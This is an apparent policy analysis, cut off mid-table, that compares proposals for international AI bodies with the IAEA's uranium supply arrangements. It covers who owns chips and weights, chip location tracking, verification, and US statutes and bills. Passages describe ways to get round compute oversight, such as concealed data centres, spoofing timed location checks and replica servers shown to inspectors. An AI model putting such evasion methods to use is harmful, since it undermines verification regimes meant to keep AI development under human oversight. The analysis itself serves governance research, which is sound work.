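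In July 2026 Altman proposed a bargain of this kind from the supplier's side. His *Financial Times* article called for a US-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to nations and companies "that participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). He named the IAEA as one model for the forum. But a company cannot guarantee supply that its own government may stop. SiliconANGLE also reported that Anthropic had to withdraw two AI models in June, after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to them, and had since restored one.

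### One developer for the most advanced systems

The boldest plans would pool AI development itself. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a secure facility that would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most valuable human work. Member states would ban everyone else from training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. That limit was severe even then, because training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, took about 20 times as many operations by Belfield's figures.

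The consortium would work on safer designs and share the results with its members, beginning with scientific advances such as new medicines. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but few to have access to the most sensitive research. A footnote adds an optional "compute bank", which would let outside users run work remotely on the consortium's machines. Few AI proposals include a pooled stock like this that others can draw on. The machines would stay where they were, much as the American uranium did until the IAEA asked for it. In September 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti 2026), by one of the three authors, called for an outright prohibition of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

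Other proposals invoke the Baruch Plan by name. In 2024 the Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* called for a global federal organisation to manage AI's risks and opportunities. By 2026 the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI was holding private consultations on a treaty led by the United States and China. It reported having working channels to four of the twelve "power brokers" it had identified.

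ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) drew the more cautious lesson from 1946 that states resist giving up sovereignty even when they would benefit. The advocacy group therefore suggested building trust first through shared standards, shared code repositories and outside audits. Only the repositories would pool an asset, and ControlAI did not say whose code would go into them.

Belfield also describes a joint developer, but limits it to the United States, its allies and leading companies. He bases it mainly on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Allies would contribute money, chip-making capacity, researchers and cheap electricity, while the computing clusters would be in the United States. After a successful pilot, manufacturers might sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually only to it. Users in member countries could query the finished model remotely,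 or licensed national bodies could receive the weights.

The fullest draft of terms is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author calls work in progress. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would contribute money, services or products, and the organisation would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States. Non-members that did not train the largest models would receive a share of the profits and restricted access to the project's models.

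### Ownership and legal authority

| Proposal | What would move | Who would own it | Legal basis offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's inspection agency | Reports, test results, access for auditors | Companies keep chips and models | International standards applied through national regulation |
| O'Keefe | Model access, computing capacity, expertise, cash | Not specified | Agreement among states, national regulation, export controls |
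| Belfield's chip agreement | Advanced chips | The buyers | Agreement among exporting states, building on export controls |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | The right to develop the most advanced AI | Not specified; the consortium controls the models | Treaty and national bans |
| Belfield's joint developer | Money, chips, staff, energy; perhaps model weights to members | Jointly bought chips; ownership of models not specified | Agreement with allies; Defense Production Act |
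| Forethought | Money, services, products | The organisation owns the models | Draft treaty |

Most of these plans do not identify a domestic law that would let the US government hand over the assets. O'Keefe relies on export controls, which let a government stop a company from selling goods abroad but do not give the government title to them. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside the legislation their ban would need. Forethought's draft treaty has clauses on equity, voting and intellectual property, but does not specify how a member country's legislature would approve that country's contribution.

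Belfield is a partial exception. He thinks the government might rely mainly on the Defense Production Act, under which it can require companies to fill its orders before any others. That would help it obtain chips and services quickly, but he does not explain what would let it pass them on to an international body. He also doubts that the government could take the companies over, since buying them would cost trillions of dollars and expropriation would meet strong legal and political opposition. He instead proposes a partnership that companies would join willingly because they could profit from it.

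None of these plans appears to rely on the IAEA's supply provisions, whether Article IX of the Statute, the Participation Act or the 1959 agreement. O'Keefe borrows Eisenhower's title and calls the agency's benefit-sharing a useful precedent, but notes that some people in developing countries feel such programmes have fallen short. Belfield comes closest, comparing the transfer of model weights to licensed national bodies with the shipment of low-enriched uranium from an enrichment plant to power stations. In a footnote, he likens this to Eisenhower's proposed nuclear bank, though he dates the speech to September 1954 instead of December 1953. He concludes from the comparison that someone must monitor the recipients, but does not examine the contracts under which the uranium moved.

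The neglect is understandable, because most states found it easier to buy directly and made little use of the American pledge to supply the IAEA. But the supply clauses worked for the states that used them, such as Finland and the Congo. An AI proposal that needs transfer terms could start from those clauses.

### Is AI too different?

Critics of the IAEA analogy point out that AI, unlike uranium, is easy to copy and mostly privately owned. They add that it changes faster than institutions do, and that governments lack the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima. Hatz finds these objections throughout the works she reviewed, many of which also conclude that governments should not copy any single existing institution.

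Belfield replies that although the finished model may be intangible, training it is a physical process that takes enormous numbers of chips and as much electricity as a city. He also says the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one, with only one to three manufacturers for many steps in making AI chips, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of equipment under international nuclear export rules. He answers the objection about private ownership by saying that regulators would need to watch only five to ten very large companies. He thinks testing by government institutes will supply the evidence of danger that is now in dispute.

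Belfield's reply is convincing for chips but much weaker for trained weights. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who worked with Belfield on the control of computing power, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Belfield also acknowledges that his case weakens if better methods let developers do more with less computing power.

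The thresholds in the proposals show how hard it is to set a lasting quantity limit. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023 to ban outside training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while Forethought set its threshold at 10<sup>27</sup> in January 2026, a thousand times higher. The IAEA's "significant quantity" for uranium has not changed since at least 1980. A law that limited an AI contribution by quantity, as Congress limited uranium, would need a regular way to revise the number.

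Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that an analogy can be useful without supplying a template. It gives people concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows them what failed, and makes ambitious ideas respectable. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but anyone reusing a legal clause must also show that it fits the asset, and whether it does may differ between chips and weights.

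The two sides also disagree about whether the IAEA has succeeded. Some critics say it has failed, while Belfield counts its standards and monitoring as remarkable successes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the agency's discovery of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. The same case also supports the critics, because the discovery did not stop the programme. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

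### Did supply spread the bomb?

A more damaging criticism of the nuclear example is that "Atoms for Peace" helped countries acquire weapons. Critics usually cite India's nuclear test of May 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor under a 1956 agreement, and the United States had sold India the heavy water needed to run it. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes and called its test a peaceful explosion.

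The charge is strong against the wider policy, because a reactor meant for research produced the explosive and years of civilian cooperation had trained people who could use it. The charge is weaker against supply through the IAEA. India obtained the reactor and the heavy water directly from the two governments, under agreements older than the agency, and neither supplier had secured the right to verify India's promise. The case is therefore strongest as evidence against supply without inspection. It also shows the weakness of an undefined promise, because India could argue that a bomb test was peaceful.

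Defenders of supply answer, as Fischer did, that the technology would have spread anyway. Rosenthal and Stern, whose 2019 account appears in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, call secrecy and denial "waning assets" that lose their effect as countries industrialise. In 1960 John F. Kennedy worried that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964. As of 2023 nine countries had nuclear weapons, only three of which had acquired them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. These figures count against the most alarming version of the charge against supply, but they do not show that supply was harmless, because alliances, sanctions and export controls also held the number down.

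O'Keefe takes seriously the danger that a state might join, collect chips and model weights, then leave and keep them. He concludes that benefits must be generous enough to attract members yet still safe if a member defects. Several of the benefits he lists, such as cash and remote access to a model, would meet this test because a supplier can cut them off, but weights would not. If Belfield's partnership sent weights to national bodies, monitors would have to prevent both copying and further training that gave the model dangerous abilities. India only had to reinterpret its promise about the reactor, and a recipient of weights could do the same with a promise about "safe" or "peaceful" use.

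### Concentration of power

A single international developer would also hold great power. Altman warned in New Delhi about centralising AI in one company or country, and an international body could centralise it too. Belfield concedes that his partnership might reduce perhaps four leading projects to one, with less experimentation and more bureaucracy. But he argues that rising costs are already concentrating AI in a few companies, and that a project run by several elected governments, with oversight by Congress and the courts, would be harder to misuse than one run by a single firm or state. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories if a single site slowed research, though this would be somewhat less secure.

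Forethought's proposal includes the most specific protections. Leaders of all nine founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

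The draft treaty is weaker than this summary suggests, because it requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. Companies may buy up to 23 percent of the equity but cannot vote. If they bought the full 23 percent and their shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percent, or 67.5 percent of the votes, just enough to take major decisions alone. Anyone using the draft would need to restore the requirement for the founders' consent.

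Rivals may object even if the voting rules work as intended. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to cement American dominance, and that a plan to lock in one country's lead in AI would look just as unfair. Forethought would invite China to buy in, but not as a founder. Belfield would exclude adversaries because of the risk of espionage. He hopes to reassure them by sharing some test results and perhaps allowing inspections.

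Allies have reason to be careful too. In Belfield's partnership, the United States would probably make the decisions, and its partners' main protection would be the right to withdraw. He mentions the wartime precedent of Britain and Canada, which gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, had no part in its decisions, and were denied access to the bomb after the war. By then, they could not have recovered their contributions by withdrawing.

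## Which AI assets could be transferred on similar terms

Five features of enriched uranium made the 1959 pledge easy to put into a contract. The US government owned the material, and technicians could measure it by weight and enrichment. Reactors used it up, so recipients needed more to keep them running. The United States could keep the uranium at home until the IAEA called for it, and recipients could in principle return what they had not used.

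The table compares AI assets with uranium on these five points, as of late 2026 in the United States. Computing time is the most similar to uranium, and model weights are among the least similar.

| Asset | Does the government own it? | Can it be measured? | Is it used up? | Can it stay at home until called for? | Can the recipient return it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in 1959 | Yes, all of it | Yes, by weight and enrichment | Yes | Yes | Yes, if unused |
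| Chips | A small share | Yes, by number and type | No, but they soon become outdated | Yes, but idle chips lose value | Yes, at a lower value |
| Computing time | Only on federal machines | Yes, in chip-hours | Yes | Yes | Nothing to return; the supplier can stop |
| Access to a model | No, it has a customer's licence | Yes, by amount of text processed | Only the computing time is | Yes | Nothing to return; the supplier can close the account |
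| Model weights | Not those of the leading models | A copy can, the number of copies cannot | No | Until the first copy leaves | Not reliably |
| Methods and safety tools | Some | Hardly | No | Until disclosure | No |
| Data | Some large scientific collections | By volume, not by value | No | Until the first copy leaves | Not reliably |
| Staff | Nobody owns them; some are federal employees | By number and months | No | Yes | They can go home, but what they taught remains |

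### Who owns the machines

Chips, computing time and model access all depend on the same data centres, and a few companies own most of the equipment in them. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

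According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity used by two of the leading model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A government that wanted to offer an international body the use of an OpenAI model would therefore need OpenAI's consent and a cloud company's machines to run the model on. The AEC did not have to bring together separate owners in this way in 1959.

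In Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers worldwide, the private sector's share of capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 percent. The public share includes universities and other governments, so the US government's own share is smaller.

The main federal assets are the Energy Department's supercomputers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) announced two, Lux and Discovery, and *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Lux was running. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes two more. NNSA (2026), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, unveiled plans in July 2026 for another two at Los Alamos.

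| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | How the department gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD | Partnership; uses Oracle's cloud technology |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD | Competitive procurement |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Partnership |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Partnership |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise |

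The last column matters for determining who holds title. A government that buys a machine normally owns it, but under the partnership model the department and the companies share computing power and infrastructure, according to MeriTalk, so the government may be able to pledge only its share of the computing time. Oracle also agreed to give the department immediate access to AI computing, which is a right of use without ownership. Lawyers would have to read each contract to find out whether the department could transfer its time to an international body.

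These machines are small by industry standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Even if each Blackwell chip counts as three H100s, Solstice would have less than a fifth of that. The federal government could support research projects with its own machines, but it could not match a leading company without buying or renting much more computing power.

### Chips

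Chips are the AI asset that most resembles a shipment of fuel. Inspectors can count them and check their serial numbers, and a recipient can ship them back. The contracts of the 1960s would need little change. The US government could buy chips on the open market and either pass title to the international body on export, as it did with Finland's fuel, or lease them, as it leased uranium to Uruguay. A lease would give it a stronger claim to their return.

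The main difference is that chips lose value much faster than uranium. A kilogram of uranium-235 stored in the United States since 1959 could still fuel a reactor today. In Epoch AI's data, the computing power of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold each year. If that growth continued, a body that received a machine equal to the world's largest would, five years later, have less than 1 percent of the computing power of the largest machine at that time.

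A government could copy the 1959 promise by storing a fixed number of chips until someone asked for them, but the chips would lose much of their value in storage. It would make more sense to promise a certain amount of computing power at delivery, with replacements at set intervals. The 20-year term of the American agreement would be far too long for a fixed list of hardware.

Chips also give the supplier less leverage than reactor fuel does, because a reactor stops without new fuel, while a chip keeps working after the supplier cuts off deliveries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of one American computing centre where staff replaced only about 0.45 percent of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips a year. A recipient cut off for breaking the rules would therefore fall behind gradually, as others received newer chips.

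### Computing time

A supplier of computing time lets others run programs on machines it keeps. This is very close to the uranium pledge, because the supplier holds the asset until the body asks for it, and the asset is then used up. A contract can state the amount in chip-hours. For example, a tenth of Equinox for one year would be 1,000 chips for 8,760 hours, or about 8.8 million chip-hours.

The contract would also have to say how many chips the body could use at once. The same 8.8 million chip-hours could be supplied as 1,000 chips for a year or all 10,000 for five weeks. Training a large model takes many chips working together, whereas a health ministry running a finished model might need a few chips all year. The 1959 agreement left the delivery schedule to be settled order by order, and a computing pledge could be handled the same way.

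The United States kept any uranium the agency did not request, but computing time cannot be saved. A supplier of computing time would therefore want notice of each request and the right to use the capacity until the agency needs it. It would also face the argument Congress had in 1974, when members objected to committing scarce enrichment capacity to foreign customers.

The supplier can end access to computing time at any moment, but a recipient that has already trained a model and downloaded the weights keeps them. Reactor fuel posed a similar problem because it produced plutonium, and the IAEA Statute set rules for both. An agreement on computing time would need a rule for newly trained weights. It could require them to stay on the supplier's machines, or restrict users to running models that the body has already approved.

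None of these arrangements would transfer title to the machines. The government could pledge computing time it already controls, and so could a company. But a cloud company that has rented its chips to a developer has already sold that time, so it would have to add capacity or wait for the contract to end.

### Access to a finished model

Most users never receive a model's weights. They send text or data to a server, which runs the model and returns an answer. Providers already measure this use for billing and can close an account within minutes.

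Suppliers are protected because they can easily cut off access, but this also worries recipients. After restrictions like those on two Anthropic models in June 2026, a country could lose a model on which it had built public services, even if it had broken no rules. The IAEA fuel bank addressed the same fear by setting the conditions for release in advance. An international body could ask AI suppliers for a minimum notice period or a list of permitted reasons for cutting off access.

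The developer controls the model, and a federal agency that uses it is a customer. Agencies generally buy commercial software on the same terms as other customers, and those terms seldom allow them to resell it or give it away. The government could still pay for the body's access, but the developer would have to accept the body and its members as users.

Even if the weights stay in the United States, a recipient can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation. The supplier can limit this by monitoring for unusual use and capping queries, but close monitoring also lets the supplier read what a foreign ministry or hospital is asking. If the international body ran the servers, members would not have to show their queries to an American company, but the body would need the weights.

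### Model weights

The developer that trains a model normally controls its weights, and private companies control those of the leading commercial models. Calling this control "title" is imprecise, because secrecy and contracts protect weights more clearly than property law does, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers them. The federal government may also have rights in some models. The Department of Energy expects scientists to use Discovery to train models for hard scientific problems, and its contracts with laboratories and companies would determine who could transfer those models.

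A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Congress's main control in 1957 was a limit on quantity, which would achieve little for weights because they are so easy to copy. With enough chips, even a single copy can serve any number of users, whereas a kilogram of uranium yields a limited amount of energy.

A supplier of model weights can ask a recipient to delete its copy, and the recipient can show inspectors an empty drive, but inspectors cannot prove that no other copy exists. Transferring weights is therefore more like disclosing a reactor design than lending nuclear fuel.

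Encryption could narrow the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that can hold secret keys and run programs out of the owner's reach. A supplier could send encrypted weights that only approved chips could unlock and renew the key every few weeks, which would make the transfer more like a lease. But the recipient would have the chips in its own building and could spend months trying to break their protection. If it succeeded once, the supplier would permanently lose control of the weights.

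### Methods, data, safety tools and staff

The government may not know companies' secret training methods, so it may be unable to transfer them itself. In the closest nuclear precedent, a private manufacturer sold Finland a reactor and the government only gave permission. An AI company could similarly sell engineering help to an international body. For the most sensitive methods, the staged release in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report is a better model.

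**Safety tools** include tests for dangerous abilities and software that monitors what a model does. Suppliers could publish many of them, as governments published reactor data at Geneva in 1955, because suppliers gain when their rivals' systems are safer. Some tests are poor candidates for publication because a developer can train its model to pass a published test without making the model safer, and a test of knowledge about biological weapons may contain some of that knowledge. The body could keep such tests confidential and run them itself.

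The US government holds a large amount of data, and Argonne plans to connect its new machines to the Energy Department's scientific instruments and data. Anything federal employees write as part of their jobs has no copyright in the United States. Company data is harder to transfer because much of it belongs to others, and a licence to train on a text may not include the right to pass it on. Data can be copied as easily as weights, so the government should contribute only data it could accept losing control of.

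**Staff.** Section 6 of the Participation Act gives only federal employees the right to return to their jobs. Companies would have to guarantee their own researchers' jobs and decide what those researchers could reveal. They might agree to lend safety researchers before the engineers who run their training, because sharing safety work usually gives away less of their commercial lead.

### Accounting for chips

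Nuclear inspectors can keep accounts of uranium because it cannot be copied. They compare the amount that entered a plant with the amount that left and ask about any difference. A body that supplies chips to its members could keep similar accounts, and it would need to track only the chips it had supplied. Enforcing a worldwide limit on AI training would be harder because the body would also have to find chips that nobody had declared.

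The second task is much harder, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. (The figures match Epoch AI's estimates of computing power, so the unit is probably H100-equivalents rather than individual chips.) Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total, although it was looking only for large sites.

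Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones look like ordinary buildings:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

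Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one test, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all those below. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the test did not involve anyone trying to hide a data centre. They conclude that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if their owners concealed them.

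Whether a hidden site matters depends on how strict the rules are. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and might sustain 40 percent of that during training. At that rate, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues in about a month. A site with 10,000 would need about eight years to reach Forethought's threshold of 10<sup>27</sup>. Inspectors could probably enforce the higher limit with present methods, but not the lower one. Better training methods would weaken both limits by letting developers get more from the same number of operations.

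### Checking where supplied chips are

Tracking known chips is more practical, and most of the recent work on it concerns American export controls. Each advanced chip has a secret key that proves its identity. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location.

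Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a basic version for the H100. They estimate the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A smuggler could use an unusually fast private line to make a distant chip seem closer, or take over one of the servers.

*Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise, discusses a study that Feldgoise and two colleagues carried out at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They assessed whether methods of tracking chips were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only timed replies and physical inspections met all four standards. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies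 did. The simulations depend on assumptions about smugglers, but such a consistent result is a good reason to use timed replies first and send inspectors to check suspicious cases.

The two studies disagree about asking owners to send chips in for checking. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective. An inspector would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy or another approved office. Feldgoise and colleagues think mail-in checks are not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner could put the right serial number on the wrong chip. To deserve its high rating, the method would have to include embassy staff powering up each chip and checking its secret key.

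Inspectors can be fooled too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and set out non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to count. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Nuclear inspectors measure the material as well as reading the label, and chip inspectors would likewise need to check the chips themselves.

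Current checks have not prevented large-scale chip smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though the true number is very uncertain. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its location tool, which then covered more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. An international body could make such a tool a condition of supply from the start, which is easier than adding it to chips already sold.

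### Checking what the chips do

Knowing where a chip is does not tell inspectors what it is computing. The IAEA could tell from the fuel and the reactor's records whether the operator had run the reactor as declared, but chips look the same whether they are serving a hospital or training a prohibited model.

Researchers have proposed several ways to check:

- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. Inspectors could use the record as evidence of what the chips did, but it would not help them find undeclared chips.
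- *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that developers submit their training code for review, and that software scan users' questions and the model's answers for prohibited research.
- Koopmanschap and Barten describe a combination of cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared work. If inspectors still had doubts, the operator could cut the power to the whole site.
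- A meter inside the chip could count its operations. An estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* allows 18 months to four years for development and another four for wide use. Chips supplied before then would be outdated by the time the meters were common.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect their combination to be enough for declared sites, but this is a judgement about what is technically possible and does not rest on a trial between rival governments. Scanning every question and answer would be far more intrusive than weighing fuel. The IAEA Statute's rule against disclosing industrial secrets would have to cover users' private information as well.

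Accounting is easiest when the supplier keeps the chips and lets recipients use them. The supplier then knows which chips a recipient has used and for how long, and can refuse a job before it starts. It does not have to find the chips or trust someone else's records, though it may still misjudge the purpose of a job.

Uranium accounting also has limits, because accurate records of what a body has supplied do not rule out a separate programme that uses something else. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early inspections, which focused on particular facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s.

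### When a member breaks the rules

Suppose an international body receives a copy of a model's weights and 2.5 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent, which contains 100 kilograms of uranium-235. It keeps 70 kilograms of the uranium-235 in a depot abroad and supplies the other 30 to a member for a small reactor. It also gives that member a copy of the weights. The member then breaks its promise of peaceful use. By then, 10 of its 30 kilograms are still in unused fuel and 20 have gone into the reactor, which has consumed half of that 20.

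| | Uranium-235 | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Still under the body's control | 70 kg | The body's own copy |
| Used up | 10 kg | Nothing |
| What the body can ask the member to return | 10 kg in unused fuel and 10 kg in used fuel, with the plutonium formed there | The member's copy |
| How the body can check the return | Measure the fuel and compare it with the records | It cannot rule out other copies |
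| What the member keeps if it refuses | At most 20 kg, plus the plutonium | A complete model |
| What the body can withhold | The next fuel delivery | Newer versions and computing time |

The body may not recover the uranium, but it knows how much is missing. Twenty kilograms is less than the IAEA's significant quantity for either low-enriched or highly enriched uranium, and the member would have to enrich the uranium much further to make a bomb. The plutonium is a separate danger, but the member would first have to extract it from highly radioactive fuel.

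Once a member has the weights, the body cannot limit the loss. The member can run the model on any suitable chips it has, retrain it to remove its safeguards and give copies to others. Even if the member deletes its copy in front of inspectors, the body cannot be sure the breach is over. The model will become outdated as better ones appear, but any dangerous abilities it has will remain.

If the body instead kept the weights on its own servers and gave the member only an account, it could close the account without the member's help. The member would keep the answers it had already received and anything it had learned or trained from them, but it would not have the model. In this respect, remote access is safer than supplying uranium, because the agency could recover fuel only if the state that had it agreed to hand it over.

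## What a US law for AI transfers would need to say

No current US statute appears to authorise a standing supply of AI assets to an international body. The Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property, so an agency needs a law that permits it to give away a computer or time on one. One of several general laws might permit a small or fully paid transfer.

### General powers that come close

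Federal property law lets agencies transfer equipment they no longer need. That could cover a retired machine, but not the supercomputers the Energy Department has just installed.

The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 is more useful. Section 301 lets the president make voluntary contributions to international organisations, and section 607 lets federal agencies provide them with goods and services for payment. The Energy Department could arguably sell computing time to an international body under section 607. But both powers must be used for the Act's aims, which are mainly economic development and relief, so they would better suit a body that runs medical models for poor countries than a joint laboratory for advanced AI.

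Under the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980, as later amended, federal laboratories can contribute staff, equipment, services and intellectual property, but not money, to joint research with an outside partner. This authority might cover a project to test models for dangerous abilities. But each agreement covers particular research and does not create a stock of AI assets that other countries can draw on.

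Congress has expressly authorized pooling only in the U.S. Code section *International atomic pool*. That section covers only atomic energy, so it would not authorize the US to supply computing time or AI models.

### Why an export licence is not enough

The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and has changed the list of chips and destinations several times. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule on chips and model weights and would rescind it. Its restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggest that it still claims some power over foreign access to models.

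If an international body in Geneva wanted 1,000 advanced chips owned by a company in Texas, an export licence would allow the company to ship them. But the licence would not require the company to sell the chips, and it would neither give the government title to them nor fund their purchase. The export regulations already contain an exception for equipment and software that the IAEA uses in its safeguards work. A similar exception for an AI body would greatly reduce its paperwork, but the body would still need a supplier for the chips.

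Nuclear law treats supply and export as separate steps. The Energy Department has the power to supply uranium to the IAEA, but still needs an export licence for nearly all shipments. Before a licence can be issued, section 126 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the State Department to report, normally within 60 days, the executive branch's judgement that the export would not harm defence and security.

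### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI (the most capable models). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

The strongest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials require limits on how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or on what goes into making them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists its aims as safety frameworks, incident reports, more openness, and emergency power to stop a dangerous model. According to Targeted News Service, Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act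 on 3 December. It would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Neither the SAFE AI Act outline nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a power to give AI assets to an international body.

The third proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. The July version, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would affect transfers in three ways without authorising any:

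- Large developers would have to protect unpublished weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer".
- A developer would have to update its registration by the date on which a model changed owner.
- Making a model available to others for use or copying would count as deploying it, even abroad, unless the main purpose was to develop or test it.

A company that gave a model's weights to an international body for its members to use would therefore probably count as deploying the model. The new regulator could not fill the gap with its own rules. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the regulator's rulemaking power as narrow, with set tasks such as licensing outside auditors.

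The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to putting the assets themselves in government hands. Developers would have to give the energy secretary their weights, code and training data on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would use these for testing and would draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would hold copies, but the bill would not give it title to them or let it pass them on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* lists international coordination among the ways to develop the bill.

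Two other proposals cover international cooperation. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a June draft with a title on research, development and international cooperation. Its sponsors spoke of American-led technical standards and work with "like-minded partners". The draft borrows from the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which groups international cooperation with voluntary standards and testing facilities. Governments can cooperate in these ways without handing over chips or models.

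None of these proposals appears to contain a transfer clause. If Congress passed one and later authorised transfers, it would have to decide which law prevails when a regulator blocks a model that the government has promised to supply.

### Twelve clauses and their nuclear sources

| Clause | Nuclear source | Change needed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Title or a right of use | Sections 52 and 55, Atomic Energy Act | Power and money to buy from private owners |
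| Named recipient | Section 54 | Rules on who may use what the body receives |
| Permitted purposes | IAEA Statute; section 3, Participation Act | A list of allowed and banned uses |
| Quantity limit and match | Section 54 | A unit that allows for better chips |
| Price and limit on gifts | Section 54 | A minimum based on what the government pays |
| President's finding and review by Congress | Section 123 | Deadlines that suit computing time |
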